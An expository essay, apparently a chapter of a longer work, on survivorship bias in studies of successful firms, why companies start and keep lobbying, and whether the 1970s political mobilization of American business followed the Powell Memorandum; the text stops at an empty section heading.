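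The founders of many of these companies have long since retired or died, so their ambition cannot directly explain why their successors still open stores. The successors may expect growth to be profitable, as Penrose thought, or expect to be paid more for running a larger company. They may also owe their jobs to a board that promoted people who had expanded their departments.

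## What can be inferred from the firms that survived?

Someone studying how today's large companies grew can interview their managers and read their annual reports. Companies that started at the same time and closed are much harder to study, and most people who write about business success leave them out. The resulting error, called survivorship bias, can make a useless practice look valuable or luck look like skill, because the failed companies may have had the same traits as the survivors.

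### A million pairs of coin tossers

Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show how long luck can last. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each toss gives one player in the pair a point, and the pair stops playing as soon as their scores are level again. Alchian wrote that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

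We can check these figures. Four tosses can turn out in 16 equally likely ways. In six of them the players finish level, and in six they have not been level at any point since the start. These two counts are equal for any even number of tosses, *n*, so the chance that a pair is still playing is the same as the chance that each player has won exactly half the tosses:

chance of still playing = *n*! / [(*n*/2)!² × 2ⁿ] ≈ √(2/(π*n*)).

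The approximation uses Stirling's formula for large factorials. Ten years contain about 105 million tosses, which gives each pair a 0.000078 chance of remaining, or 78 pairs in a million. After a thousand years, about 8 pairs remain. Alchian's figures were therefore somewhat high, but his point is still valid.

Fewer than 5,000 of the million pairs survive the first day. But a pair that has lasted ten years has a 71 percent chance of lasting another ten, because by then one player is usually far ahead, much as a lucky firm may have built up a large cash reserve. Hannan and Freeman expected older organizations to fail less often because they had become more reliable. The coin tossers learn nothing, but failure also becomes rarer among them with age.

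Alchian concluded that we can infer nothing from a company's surviving for a century until we know how many companies started, and how large and risky their ventures were. Suppose every firm has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, whatever it does. About 0.6 percent of firms will then last a century. If 100,000 firms started, we should expect about 590 to last that long by luck alone, so finding 600 would need no further explanation. If only 10,000 had started, we should expect about 59, and finding 600 would be strong evidence that some firms were different from the rest.

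### Bold firms and cautious firms

Missing failures can also mislead managers who want to learn from other companies. Jerker Denrell examined this problem in 2003 in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Many firms that try risky practices disappear, so managers who study the remaining firms see too few failures, and the practices look better than they are.

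Suppose 100 bold firms each stake everything on one new product, while 100 cautious firms spread their money over several.

| | Bold firms | Cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lost $4 million and closed | 40 | 10 |
| Earned $1 million | 20 | 80 |
| Earned $6 million | 40 | 10 |
| Average result of all 100 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average result of survivors | $4.3 million | $1.6 million |

Boldness makes no difference to the average result and makes a firm four times as likely to close. But a researcher who studied only the survivors would find that bold firms earned nearly three times as much as cautious ones, and one who studied only the 50 most successful firms would find that 40 were bold.

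Selection has reduced bold firms from 50 percent of all firms to 40 percent. If other managers copy the most profitable survivors, boldness may become more common again.

Denrell argued that surviving firms give misleading support to several common practices, including putting all of a company's resources in one place. According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell came to the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, where the speaker said that these founders persisted after early failures and won over people who doubted them. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities. He also questioned the popular advice to concentrate on one core business, since some companies that did so, such as Kodak and Xerox, had performed very badly.

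In finance, researchers can measure the error because they can recover the records of closed funds. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites estimates that leaving out closed funds overstates mutual fund returns by 1 to 2 percentage points a year.

People may not correct for a biased sample even when they know it is biased. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants founders of five startups that had each reached a value of a billion dollars. Some participants saw only founders who had graduated from college, and others saw only founders of the same companies who had dropped out. All participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded such a company. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout,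 although they acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. The prize was only a dollar and most participants probably knew little about the subject, so an experienced investor might react less strongly.

### What became of the excellent companies

Much business advice comes from lists of successful companies. In *In Search of Excellence* (1982), Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman described eight properties shared by the companies they chose, such as a "bias for action." Jim Collins co-wrote *Built to Last* (1994) and then wrote *Good to Great* (2001), which found seven characteristics in 11 companies. Collins compared his companies with less successful ones, which partly answers Denrell's objection.

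In McKinsey's *What happened to the world’s “greatest” companies?*, the consultant Chris Bradley followed the shares of the 50 companies in these three books for 20 years after publication, or 15 for *Good to Great*. An investor who bought all of them would have beaten the market by 1.7 percent, apparently a yearly figure. But any one company had only a 52 percent chance of beating the market. Eight companies beat it by more than 5 percent, while twice as many fell short by that much. Without Wal-Mart, Intel and Philip Morris, the advantage almost disappeared. All 18 companies in *Built to Last* survived, but three from the other books, including Circuit City, filed for bankruptcy.

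Share returns are a harsh test of these companies because investors pay more for shares in a company they already admire, so the company could remain excellent and still give them only an ordinary return. Bradley thinks that outside trends mattered more than the quality of the companies. Wal-Mart, for example, benefited from the spread of computerized supply chains. But he identified these trends after he knew which companies had done well, so his explanation shares some of the books' weakness.

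Even a study that includes failures can mislead if its information comes from people who know how each company turned out. The management professor Phil Rosenzweig calls this the halo effect. When a company makes money, people also think well of its leaders, strategy and culture. His example is Cisco, the networking equipment maker. According to the magazine CFO, after Cisco's share price collapsed in 2001, journalists criticized the same things about the company that they had praised before. Rosenzweig asks whether Cisco could have changed so much in a year. Liu and De Rond (2016), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, cite research in which people treated executives as heroes or villains depending on their results, even when their decisions had been identical.

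Successful managers do not always take the credit. In *What About Luck?*, Collins recalls asking Sam Siegel, an executive at the steelmaker Nucor, how the company had made so many good decisions. Siegel answered that he guessed they had just been lucky. He may have been modest, and we cannot determine from an interview whether he was right.

### How many great companies are better than lucky?

Rebecca Henderson of MIT begins her strategy course by asking about 70 students to stand and toss coins, sitting down when they get tails. After six or seven rounds one student is still standing, and she asks that student for the secret to their success. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* uses her story to point out that some great companies will have remarkable records by luck, and that anyone studying them needs to know how many.

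Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed compared real companies with simulated ones whose success was random. The blog post *Lucky or Good?* (2010) describes an early version, in which 45 of 865 companies had been among the top tenth for at least five years, compared with about 37 in the simulations. A difference of eight could easily be chance, and even if it were not, nobody could tell which of the 45 were good rather than lucky.

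*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) found more lasting high performers than luck would produce. In its model of luck, a company's rank this year affects its likely rank next year, but the same odds apply to every company. The study also found that luck produces enough long runs of success to fool many observers.

Raynor and Ahmed (2013), in *Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great*, therefore set strict standards. To enter their highest category, a company with 10 years of data had to be in the top tenth for return on assets in all 10, while a company with 45 years of data needed 16 years in the top tenth. Only 344 of more than 25,000 American companies qualified for either of their two categories. Barely 12 percent of the companies held up as superior in 19 well-known studies qualified.

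Polson and Scott (2012), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, reached a similar result with 53,038 companies in 93 countries. They compared each company with others of similar size, industry and country. They also allowed for the fact that a lucky year can lead to another good one, by counting a long record as a shorter one:

effective years = actual years × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between one year's result and the next. If *r* is 0.5, a record of 20 years counts as only about 6.7. Without this correction, 1,076 companies seemed to have outperformed their peers. With it, the number fell to 262, or 0.5 percent of the total. Nine popular books had discussed 209 of the companies in the data, some of them as bad examples, and only 9 of those 209 were among the 262.

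These figures do not prove that the other companies were merely lucky. A well-run company may fail such a test because its record is short, and some of the books measured success by share returns or other standards. But the books did not check whether luck could explain the results they set out to explain.

Even a well-chosen set of companies can suggest the wrong lesson. Raynor and Ahmed compared exceptional and average companies in nine industries and at first found no consistent pattern. Innovation, risk taking and attention to customers were about as common in average companies as in great ones. They then looked at how the companies seemed to make decisions, and concluded that the best ones compete on something other than price and put raising revenue ahead of cutting costs. Because they found this pattern in 27 companies after many failed attempts, it could be a coincidence. They also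 say they do not know how the leaders came to follow these rules or whether they did so consciously, so the companies, like Friedman's leaves, may behave as if they had a plan without having one.

### Skill near the top

The most successful firms may even be less skilled than those just below them. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu simulated five million players in a game of 50 rounds, in which each success made another success more likely and each failure another failure. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, they found that players just below the top were often more skilled than those at the top. A player needed an early run of luck to get an extreme score, because the game multiplied the effect of early results.

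Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, found that something similar can happen to survivors. Half of the new firms in their model are skilled. A skilled firm's performance score is 1 plus its luck, an unskilled firm's score is its luck alone, and each firm's luck is fixed for life. In every period the worst tenth of firms fail and new firms replace them, so the score needed to survive keeps rising. The table shows the share of firms above a given score that are skilled. In the last column, luck follows a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is much more common than under a normal curve.

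| Score above | Skilled firms, normal luck | Skilled firms, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 54% | 53% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |

A very high score is good evidence of skill if luck is normally distributed, but if luck is long-tailed, almost any firm with a very high score owes it mostly to luck. In the long-tailed simulations, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. This does not happen if firms draw new luck in each period, because a firm then has to pass many separate tests. The result therefore matters most in industries where one early piece of luck, such as a patent or a good location, helps a firm for decades.

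### Do successful organizations all seek growth and influence?

Suppose 90 of the 100 largest companies have a growth target and an office in Washington. That would not show that organizations must seek growth and influence to succeed. Judging success by size guarantees that the successful companies have grown, and it leaves out any firm that chose to stay small and made good profits for fifty years.

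To support the claim, we would need to start with all the companies founded in the same years, including those that failed. If 90 percent of the failures also had growth targets, we could learn no more from the targets than from the fact that all successful executives brush their teeth, one of Denrell's classroom examples. We would also need records showing that the practice came before the success. A large company can easily afford a Washington office, so it may have opened one only after it grew. If we ask its managers years later, the halo effect may lead them to remember a strategy they never had.

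Hurst and Pugsley's survey asked founders about their growth ambitions at the start and kept track of those who failed, though only for a few years. Studies of lobbying often cover only firms that survived.

A sample of successes can still be informative if it is representative and we know how common the practice was among all the firms that started. Suppose 40 percent of a founding cohort had growth targets, compared with 60 percent of its successful members. Bayes' theorem then gives the success rate of firms with targets relative to the rest:

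(0.60/0.40) / (0.40/0.60) = 2.25.

Firms with targets succeeded more than twice as often, although better founders may have been more likely to set them. Researchers need not trace every failure to make such a comparison. When success is rare, they can study the successes alongside a random sample of the failures and correct for the difference in sampling, as Lifchits and colleagues note. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013) argue in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* that a long record of high performance can also be evidence of ability, if we allow for how much early success helps later success.

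We can infer more from survivors when something outside the firms determined which of them had the practice. Imagine that a lottery had made half of the 200 firms in the earlier example bold. Even without records of the failures, we would know that half the firms started out bold. Since bold firms make up only 40 percent of the survivors, they must have failed more often. But the lottery would not correct the comparison of profits. The surviving bold firms would still earn nearly three times as much as the surviving cautious ones, and we would need to add the losses of the firms that closed to learn that boldness had not paid.

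## Why do most firms never lobby, and why do those that start keep going?

Large companies are more likely to lobby than small ones, but most large companies never do. Since 1996, American lobbyists have had to report their clients, the issues they worked on and roughly how much money was involved, so researchers can follow the same companies for years. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2013), Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra matched these reports to 3,260 publicly traded American companies. Only 10 percent lobbied at any time between 1998 and 2006, and those that did had, on average, about four times the sales of the others.

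Firms that started lobbying rarely stopped. A firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from firms that had also lobbied the year before. If one firm in ten lobbied and that number stayed the same, an 8 percent quitting rate would mean that fewer than 1 percent of the other firms started each year.

In 2017, again 10 percent of public companies lobbied (766 of 7,646), according to *The Effects of Firms’ Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (Huneeus and Kim, 2018). More than 80 percent of the firms that lobbied in 2016 continued in 2017. Kerr and colleagues found more persistence, perhaps because their data cover only companies that lasted all nine years. *Power Law Lobbying* (Lincoln, 2020) found that firms already lobbying in 1998 accounted for about half of the growth in spending up to 2015. Corporations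 spent $3.7 billion on federal lobbying in 2024, or 86 percent of the total, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025).

### Reasons to stay out

The best-known explanation of why firms don't lobby is that they free ride, each leaving the others to pay, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a tariff would be worth $200 million to 20 equal steelmakers, and a $1 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by 5 percentage points. The campaign is worth $10 million to the industry but only $500,000 to each firm, so no firm will pay for it alone. If one steelmaker had 30 percent of the industry, the campaign would be worth $3 million to it, so it would pay and its rivals would benefit without contributing.

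Free riding explains less when a firm wants something only it can use, and much lobbying is for benefits of this kind. Huneeus and Kim found that the median bill with any lobbying attracted only two interest groups. Lincoln calculated that 98 percent of the growth in firms' lobbying spending came from causes specific to the firm, and almost none from industry-wide changes.

Many firms also have too little at stake to justify the cost. A firm new to lobbying has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business, learn the rules and work out which officials matter. In Kerr and colleagues' data, the median firm spent $74,000 in its first year of lobbying. Suppose a proposed rule would cost every company 0.1 percent of its sales, and that $74,000 of lobbying has a one-in-four chance of stopping it. Lobbying is then worthwhile only for a company with sales of more than about $300 million. Such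 costs would also explain why size is a better predictor of whether a firm lobbies than of how much a lobbying firm spends. Among lobbying firms, the correlation between sales and spending was only 0.28.

Some firms may not know what they could gain from lobbying. Benjamin Egerod argues that a lack of information keeps most companies out, and that this gives more power to those that take part.

A company that never lobbies itself may still belong to a trade association that lobbies. The US Chamber of Commerce advertises that 96 percent of its members have 100 employees or fewer. But Huneeus and Kim found that business associations account for only a small part of lobbying spending, and the associations may not serve all their members equally. Neretina (2019), in *Lobbying Externalities and Competition*, estimates that companies that do not lobby lose a combined $1.9 billion in market value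 when Congress passes a law. Neretina argues that these companies cannot offer politicians enough votes, and that other companies have captured the associations that might have represented them.

### The price of a sugar subsidy

Even the firms that take part spend little compared with what the government hands out. The economist Gordon Tullock noticed this gap in 1972, when election candidates spent about $200 million while government decisions affected hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the gap still unexplained thirty years later. Companies give to federal candidates through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations, mostly from managers. Two in five of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC. The rest could give a candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle, but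 the average corporate gift was about $1,400.

Congress renewed the sugar subsidy in 1985 by 267 votes to 146. Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a vote, and that without contributions the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210. By those figures, the industry bought 64 votes for $192,000 and received more than $5 billion over five years. If political contributions regularly brought such high returns, far more companies should have been making them.

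Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions usually buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in three out of four tests contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to lose votes. In their own analysis, the effect disappeared when they compared each legislator's votes over time. Interest groups tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, which can make a gift look like the cause of a vote. The sugar example is also a success picked out afterward, and a fair calculation of the return would include money spent on votes that were lost.

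They therefore see most political giving as consumption, like giving to charity. Top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that Americans as a whole spent on campaigns.

This explanation does not easily apply to lobbying, which companies pay for out of their own funds. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* also reports little overlap between the organizations that lobby and those that spend money on campaigns. Yet lobbying presents the same puzzle. All groups together spent $5.3 billion on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025*. The federal government spent about $7 trillion that year, so lobbying spending was less than 8 cents for every $100 of federal spending.

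Firms may spend little on lobbying because the first dollars achieve most of what lobbying can, so a high average return gives them no reason to spend more. Grotteria's *Follow the Money* suggests that political risk also limits spending. Firms that lobby for government contracts depend on who holds power, so investors demand an extra return of 6 to 8 percent a year for holding their shares. A model that includes this risk reproduces the small sums that firms spend.

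### A cost that keeps firms in

Kerr and colleagues explain persistence by the cost of starting, using a model adapted from research on international trade. A firm pays the start-up cost once. If it lobbied last year, it can continue without paying again. It therefore lobbies this year if

π + δ(*V*₁ − *V*₀) ≥ *F*(1 − *L*).

Here π is what lobbying adds to this year's profit after paying the lobbyists, *F* is the start-up cost, and *L* is 1 if the firm lobbied last year and 0 if it did not. *V*₁ is what the firm expects to be worth from next year on if it lobbies now, *V*₀ is what it expects to be worth if it does not, and δ is the discount factor. The second term on the left is an option value, because a firm that lobbies now can lobby next year without paying the start-up cost again.

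Suppose starting costs $300,000 and the discount factor is 0.9. In half of all years Congress considers a bill that matters to the firm, and lobbying then brings in $200,000 more than it costs. In quiet years lobbying loses $50,000. If starting were free, the firm would hire lobbyists in busy years and dismiss them in quiet ones. To find the option value, let *D* be the average advantage of being established at the start of a year. In a busy year the advantage is the $300,000 that a newcomer would have to pay. In a quiet year it is the option value less the $50,000 loss. So

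*D* = ½ × 300,000 + ½ × (0.9*D* − 50,000) ≈ $227,000,

and the option is worth 0.9 times that, or about $205,000. The firm will start in a busy year even though it loses $100,000 that year, and it will then keep its lobbyists through every quiet year.

History matters more if lobbying brings in only $90,000 in a busy year. A firm that already lobbies then gains $20,000 a year on average, so the option of continuing is worth $180,000 and the firm never stops. But a firm without lobbyists never starts, because even in a busy year the $90,000 plus the $180,000 is less than the $300,000 cost of starting. Two firms with identical prospects can therefore behave differently forever if one of them once hired a lobbyist for an unrelated reason, such as to give the founder's nephew a job.

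In the model, firms can also get better at lobbying with experience, as they learn how the process works and officials come to trust them. Median spending rose from $74,000 in the first year to about $200,000 among firms that kept lobbying, which fits this idea.

As with companies that reorganize repeatedly, some firms may keep lobbying because they have a lasting reason to, such as a business that depends on defense contracts, so persistence alone does not prove that starting is expensive. Kerr and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by allowing for sales, employment, research spending, imports and lasting differences between firms. In one of their main estimates, having lobbied last year raised the chance of lobbying this year by 65 percentage points. Comparing each firm with itself gave 44 points, which is probably too low because this method understates such effects when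 there are only a few years of data. The unadjusted gap between firms that had and had not lobbied must have been around 90 points, so lasting differences explain part, but not all, of the persistence.

These estimates establish that last year's lobbying matters, but there are several possible reasons. A company may want to avoid paying the start-up cost again, its lobbyists may have become more effective, or it may renew their contract each year out of routine. Routine alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because 60 percent of the firms that lobbied in two successive years changed the issues they lobbied on. Those firms were deciding what their lobbyists should do, even if they did not reconsider whether they still needed lobbyists.

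### When the visa limit fell

A change in immigration law provided a more direct test. American companies use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreigners, especially engineers and programmers, and Congress limits the number issued each year. Laws passed in 1998 and 2000 had raised the limit to 195,000, but the increase expired in 2004 and the limit fell back to 65,000. Congress had set the expiry date years earlier, so the fall was not a response to what companies were doing in 2004.

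Kerr and colleagues followed 171 companies with many patents from 2001 to 2006. They measured each company's dependence on skilled immigrants by its applications to hire H-1B workers, and also by the share of its patents whose inventors had Chinese or Indian names. If starting to lobby cost little, heavily dependent companies should have begun lobbying when the limit on H-1B visas fell, whether or not they had lobbied before.

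The share of companies lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2004. Half of those lobbying on it in 2004 had not done so the year before, but all of these new entrants had lobbied on something. Some companies that already had lobbyists took up the issue even though they hardly used skilled-worker visas. Companies that had not lobbied at all from 2001 to 2003 almost never started, however much they depended on the visas. In the larger group of 3,260 companies, Nike was the only one to take up the issue without having lobbied in those three years.

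This is good evidence that adding an issue is much easier than starting to lobby, but weaker evidence that the start-up cost kept the other companies out. A higher visa limit helps every employer that uses the visas, so a company without lobbyists could leave the work to Microsoft, which was already lobbying for it. Earlier campaigns on the issue had succeeded quickly, and most observers expected the next one to do the same, which gave companies more reason to wait. The comparison also rests on few companies, since only about 50 of the 171 never lobbied during the six years.

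A bigger threat may lead more firms to start lobbying. After President Trump raised tariffs in 2025, more than 800 companies hired new lobbyists to work on trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, though many of these companies may already have had other lobbyists.

### The lobbyist inside the firm

*The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015), by the political scientist Lee Drutman, draws on interviews with corporate lobbyists to give a different reason why firms keep lobbying. Most executives know little about Washington, so they depend on their own lobbyists to tell them which bills matter and whether the company's efforts are working. Lobbyists benefit when executives believe lobbying is worthwhile. They point out threats and opportunities, the executives come to see politics as part of the business, and the company lobbies more.

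In the model of Kerr and colleagues, a firm keeps its lobbyists because it has compared the cost of keeping them with the cost of starting again. In Drutman's account, the facts for that comparison come from the lobbyists themselves, who would lose their jobs if the firm decided to stop. Both accounts predict that firms will keep lobbying and spend more on it, so spending figures cannot show which is right. A better test would be what happens when a company's political problem permanently goes away. A firm that kept its lobbyists only to avoid the cost of starting again should then close its lobbying office, while lobbyists of the kind Drutman describes would probably find other issues for the office to work on.

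Either way, a decision to start lobbying can shape a company's behavior long after the people who made it have left. This may be true of many lobbying offices opened in the 1970s, when business lobbying grew.

Both accounts include deliberate strategy, but it plays a different role in each. Somebody expected lobbying to help when the company started lobbying, and the lobbyists plan their campaigns each year, but the decision to continue may get much less thought.

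### Does lobbying help a firm grow or survive?

Selection could make lobbying more common if lobbying firms survived or expanded more than others and kept lobbying long enough for the advantage to accumulate. They seem to lobby for long enough, since at least 80 percent of lobbying firms are still lobbying a year later, and productivity leads usually fade faster than that. It is harder to establish whether lobbying gives them any advantage, because large firms can afford more of it and would outsell small firms anyway.

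Huneeus and Kim addressed this problem using changes in congressional committee membership. A company tends to have connections with the politicians who represent the area around its headquarters. If one of them joins a committee that handles the company's business, lobbying becomes more valuable to the company for a reason it didn't control. From such changes, they estimated that 10 percent more lobbying raises a firm's revenue by 3 percent.

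This estimated return is hard to believe as a general rule. Kerr and colleagues found that the median lobbying firm spent $164,000 a year. If such a firm had sales of $1 billion, by this estimate another $16,400 of lobbying would bring in $30 million. The method also assumes that the new committee member helps the company only through its lobbying, but a legislator may direct money to a large local employer without being asked. The estimated effect on the wider economy has also changed. The 2018 draft estimated that lobbying lowers American productivity by 22 percent, while the revised version by Huneeus and Kim (2021) found that ending it would raise productivity by 6 percent.

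The best evidence on survival comes from Italy and concerns political connections rather than lobbying. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) used records of all Italian firms and workers from 1993 to 2014, and counted a firm as connected if it employed a local politician. Connected firms survived longer and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity. Market leaders were more likely than their competitors to have connections and less likely to innovate.

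In an earlier version of the paper, Akcigit and colleagues found that, among firms of similar size in the same industry, those with a connection were about 8 percent less likely to close in a given year, and those that employed a high-ranking politician were about 24 percent less likely. The earlier example was therefore generous in assuming that a Washington office halved the risk of closing. Employment at connected firms also grew about 3 percentage points faster each year.

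These differences could arise because politicians prefer to work for healthy companies. To check, Akcigit and colleagues compared firms whose politicians belonged to parties that had narrowly won or lost a local election. Chance largely decides such elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The firms on the winning side grew much more, though their productivity did not. This is strong evidence that political power helps firms grow, but the study did not test whether it helps them survive.

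Even if connections cause the whole difference in survival, selection by failure would be slow. Suppose unconnected firms close at a rate of 8 percent a year. If connections reduce that rate by 8 percent, the ratio of connected to unconnected firms would take about 100 years to double. If they reduce it by 24 percent, it would take about 34 years. Differences in growth can have a faster effect, since a firm that grows 3 percentage points faster than a rival of the same size becomes twice as large as the rival in about 23 years. Selection would therefore increase connected firms' share of the economy more than their share of all firms. Across Italian industries, an average of 4.5 percent of firms had connections, but those firms employed a third of the workers. Part of that gap exists because large firms are more likely to seek connections, or to have a politician among their many employees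 by chance.

### What shareholders get

Studies of share prices and profits often find that political activity does not improve a company's financial results. Hadani and Schuler (2013), in *In search of El Dorado*, examined 943 large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2008. Those that invested more in politics or put former officials on their boards did worse on the stock market, and those whose political spending had built up over the years also had worse accounting results. Political investment was associated with better market performance only in regulated industries, where government decisions matter most. Hadani and Schuler suggest that managers elsewhere may spend on politics for their own benefit. *Corporate Political Donations* draws the same conclusion about donations and finds almost no sign that they are an investment.

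Companies in trouble may turn to the government for help, which would make lobbying look harmful even if it worked. Lee and Lincoln (2020), in *Is Lobbying Valuable?*, tried to separate the effect of lobbying from the differences between firms that lobby and those that don't, and still found that lobbying was associated with lower firm value.

Investors reacted differently to a 2007 law that put new restrictions on lobbyists. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* reports that shares in the heaviest lobbyists fell by 0.7 percent over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days, relative to what the market would predict. Investors apparently thought these companies had lost something useful. Lobbying may pay off for the companies that do most of it and not for the rest.

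The share price, however, is the wrong measure of whether selection favors lobbying. Lobbying could raise a company's revenue and employment while lowering its value to shareholders, much as Jensen's oil companies grew by spending cash on poor projects. The findings on revenue, Italian employment and American share prices would then all be compatible. Selection by growth could spread a practice that leaves owners worse off, as long as investors did not cut off the company's funding.

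To find out whether selection has made lobbying more common in the United States, researchers would have to check whether companies without lobbyists failed more often than similar companies with them. They cannot do this with the 3,260 companies that Kerr and colleagues studied, because that panel includes only companies that lasted from 1998 to 2006. But the panel does show how much lobbying can spread without selection by failure. The number of companies in it that lobbied rose by 77 percent over those years, and since none entered or closed, the whole increase came from existing companies that started lobbying.

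## Was the political mobilization of American business in the 1970s planned?

American companies built up much of their presence in Washington in the 1970s, long before the lobbying records that Kerr and colleagues studied begin. This is probably the best case for deliberate strategy, because a written plan survives. In August 1971 a corporate lawyer named Lewis Powell advised the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business association, on how business could gain political power, and over the next ten years business gained a good deal of it. (He is not the sociologist Walter Powell, who co-wrote "The Iron Cage Revisited.")

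### What Lewis Powell proposed

Powell practiced law in Richmond, Virginia. His friend Eugene Sydnor, who chaired the Chamber's education committee, had asked him for a paper to discuss at a meeting the next day. *The Powell Memorandum* (Powell, 1971) described a broad attack on the free enterprise system. Communists and student radicals worried him less than respectable critics in universities, churches, the press and politics. He thought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader was perhaps the most effective opponent business had. Executives had mostly appeased or ignored their critics, and he called the American executive the "forgotten man" of politics. He warned that the survival of the economic system, not of any particular company, might be at stake.

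Powell wanted each large company to appoint an executive vice president to answer the attack on business. But he doubted that companies would do enough on their own, partly because none wanted "to get too far out in front." He therefore wanted the Chamber of Commerce to take the lead. He proposed that it hire scholars and speakers, review textbooks, demand equal time on campuses and television, bring court cases as the American Civil Liberties Union did, and organize the country's 20 million stockholders. He also argued that business had to learn to seek political power and use it aggressively.

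Most of these proposals concern public opinion. Powell did not mention political action committees (PACs) or explain how a company should run a Washington office. He called his views "tentative and suggestive" and recommended that the Chamber begin with a thorough study.

### A task force at Disney World

At first only a few people at the Chamber read the memo. Less than two months after Powell sent it, President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court. The columnist Jack Anderson obtained a copy and attacked it in print on September 28 and 29, 1972, according to Washington and Lee University School of Law's *Powell Memorandum*. The Chamber then published the whole text in its newsletter and offered copies to anyone who asked.

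The journalists David Sirota and Jared Jacang Maher have since found records of what the Chamber did next, which they describe in a 2025 American Prospect article adapted from their book *Master Plan*. In March 1973 the Chamber held a three-day conference at Disney World for its "Task Force on the Powell Memorandum." According to the journalists' podcast for The Lever, the task force had about 50 members, including executives from General Motors, CBS and 3M. William Whyte, US Steel's chief Washington lobbyist, chaired it. The members divided into groups on education, communications, political action and the courts, and the Chamber's board later approved a plan of action.

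In November 1974 Whyte reported that the Chamber had joined or was joining 13 court cases, nine of them about labor. It was also sending a weekly column to more than 500 newspapers. One participant, the advertising executive Barton Cummings, was preparing a national campaign to promote the American economic system. Sirota and Maher report that the campaign distributed at least 14 million booklets, illustrated with characters from the comic strip *Peanuts*.

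So leaders of the Chamber had a plan and carried out parts of it. An interviewer for Democracy Now! (2025) asked Sirota why he called this a plan if members of a class were simply acting in their own interests. He agreed that they were, but cited the meetings as evidence of a plan. The meetings are good evidence about the people who attended them. But the mobilization also involved hundreds of companies that hired their own lobbyists, and the Chamber's plan may have had little to do with those decisions.

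### How much changed

The number of companies with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to almost 2,500 in 1982, according to *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010) by the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson. These counts are rough because the registration law of the time had large gaps, but other measures also rose. *The Swarming Lobbyists*, a Time report from the late 1970s, put the number of corporations with Washington lobbies at more than 500, up from about 100 earlier. Ford went from three representatives there in the early 1960s to a full-time staff of 40 by the time of the report.

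The Chamber doubled its membership between 1974 and 1980 and tripled its budget, according to Common Dreams (2011). In 1972 the heads of some of the largest companies founded the Business Roundtable, through which chief executives lobbied in person. PACs of all kinds, including those of labor unions, gave congressional candidates $8.5 million in 1972 and $83.6 million in 1982, a fourfold increase after inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Political Action Committees*.

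Hacker and Pierson attribute this growth to organization. They argue that business leaders built associations that could act together, and that these associations changed what Congress did. Other scholars put more weight on what business was reacting to.

### Which came first, the rules or the memo?

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that companies mobilized mainly in response to new federal regulation. Washington Monthly (2021) lists regulation that came before Powell's memo. Between 1966 and 1969, Congress passed laws on car safety, product labels, meat, gas pipelines, flammable fabrics and coal mines, among other things. The Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1970 and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in April 1971.

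Much of the older regulation had covered a single industry, such as railroads or airlines. The new agencies made rules for companies in almost every industry, so steelmakers, food companies and chemical companies acquired the same opponents within a few years. The historian Benjamin Waterhouse says in *Lobbying America* (UNC College of Arts and Sciences) that this kind of regulation united large and small businesses as nothing had before.

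The timing fits Vogel's explanation, since the rules came before most of the mobilization. Business activism also predates the memo, so the memo can't have been its origin. Kim Phillips-Fein's history *Invisible Hands* (2009) traces organized business conservatism to opponents of the New Deal in the 1930s. The Business Roundtable grew partly out of groups that executives had formed in the 1960s to resist construction unions and change labor law. Powell himself wrote that corporations had long spent substantial sums on "governmental affairs."

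Regulation alone does not explain why companies acted when they did. In 1971, five years after Congress began passing these laws, Powell was complaining that executives were doing almost nothing. Companies could also free ride on one another's lobbying, a problem that associations could help reduce. Using the associations' archives for 1970 to 1975, Waterhouse found in *Reviving the Voice of Business* that a common threat had not been enough to unite businesspeople, and that association leaders first had to deal with lasting disagreements among them about the proper role of business in society. Inflation and recession then gave chief executives further reasons to cooperate.

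### Was the memo's influence a legend?

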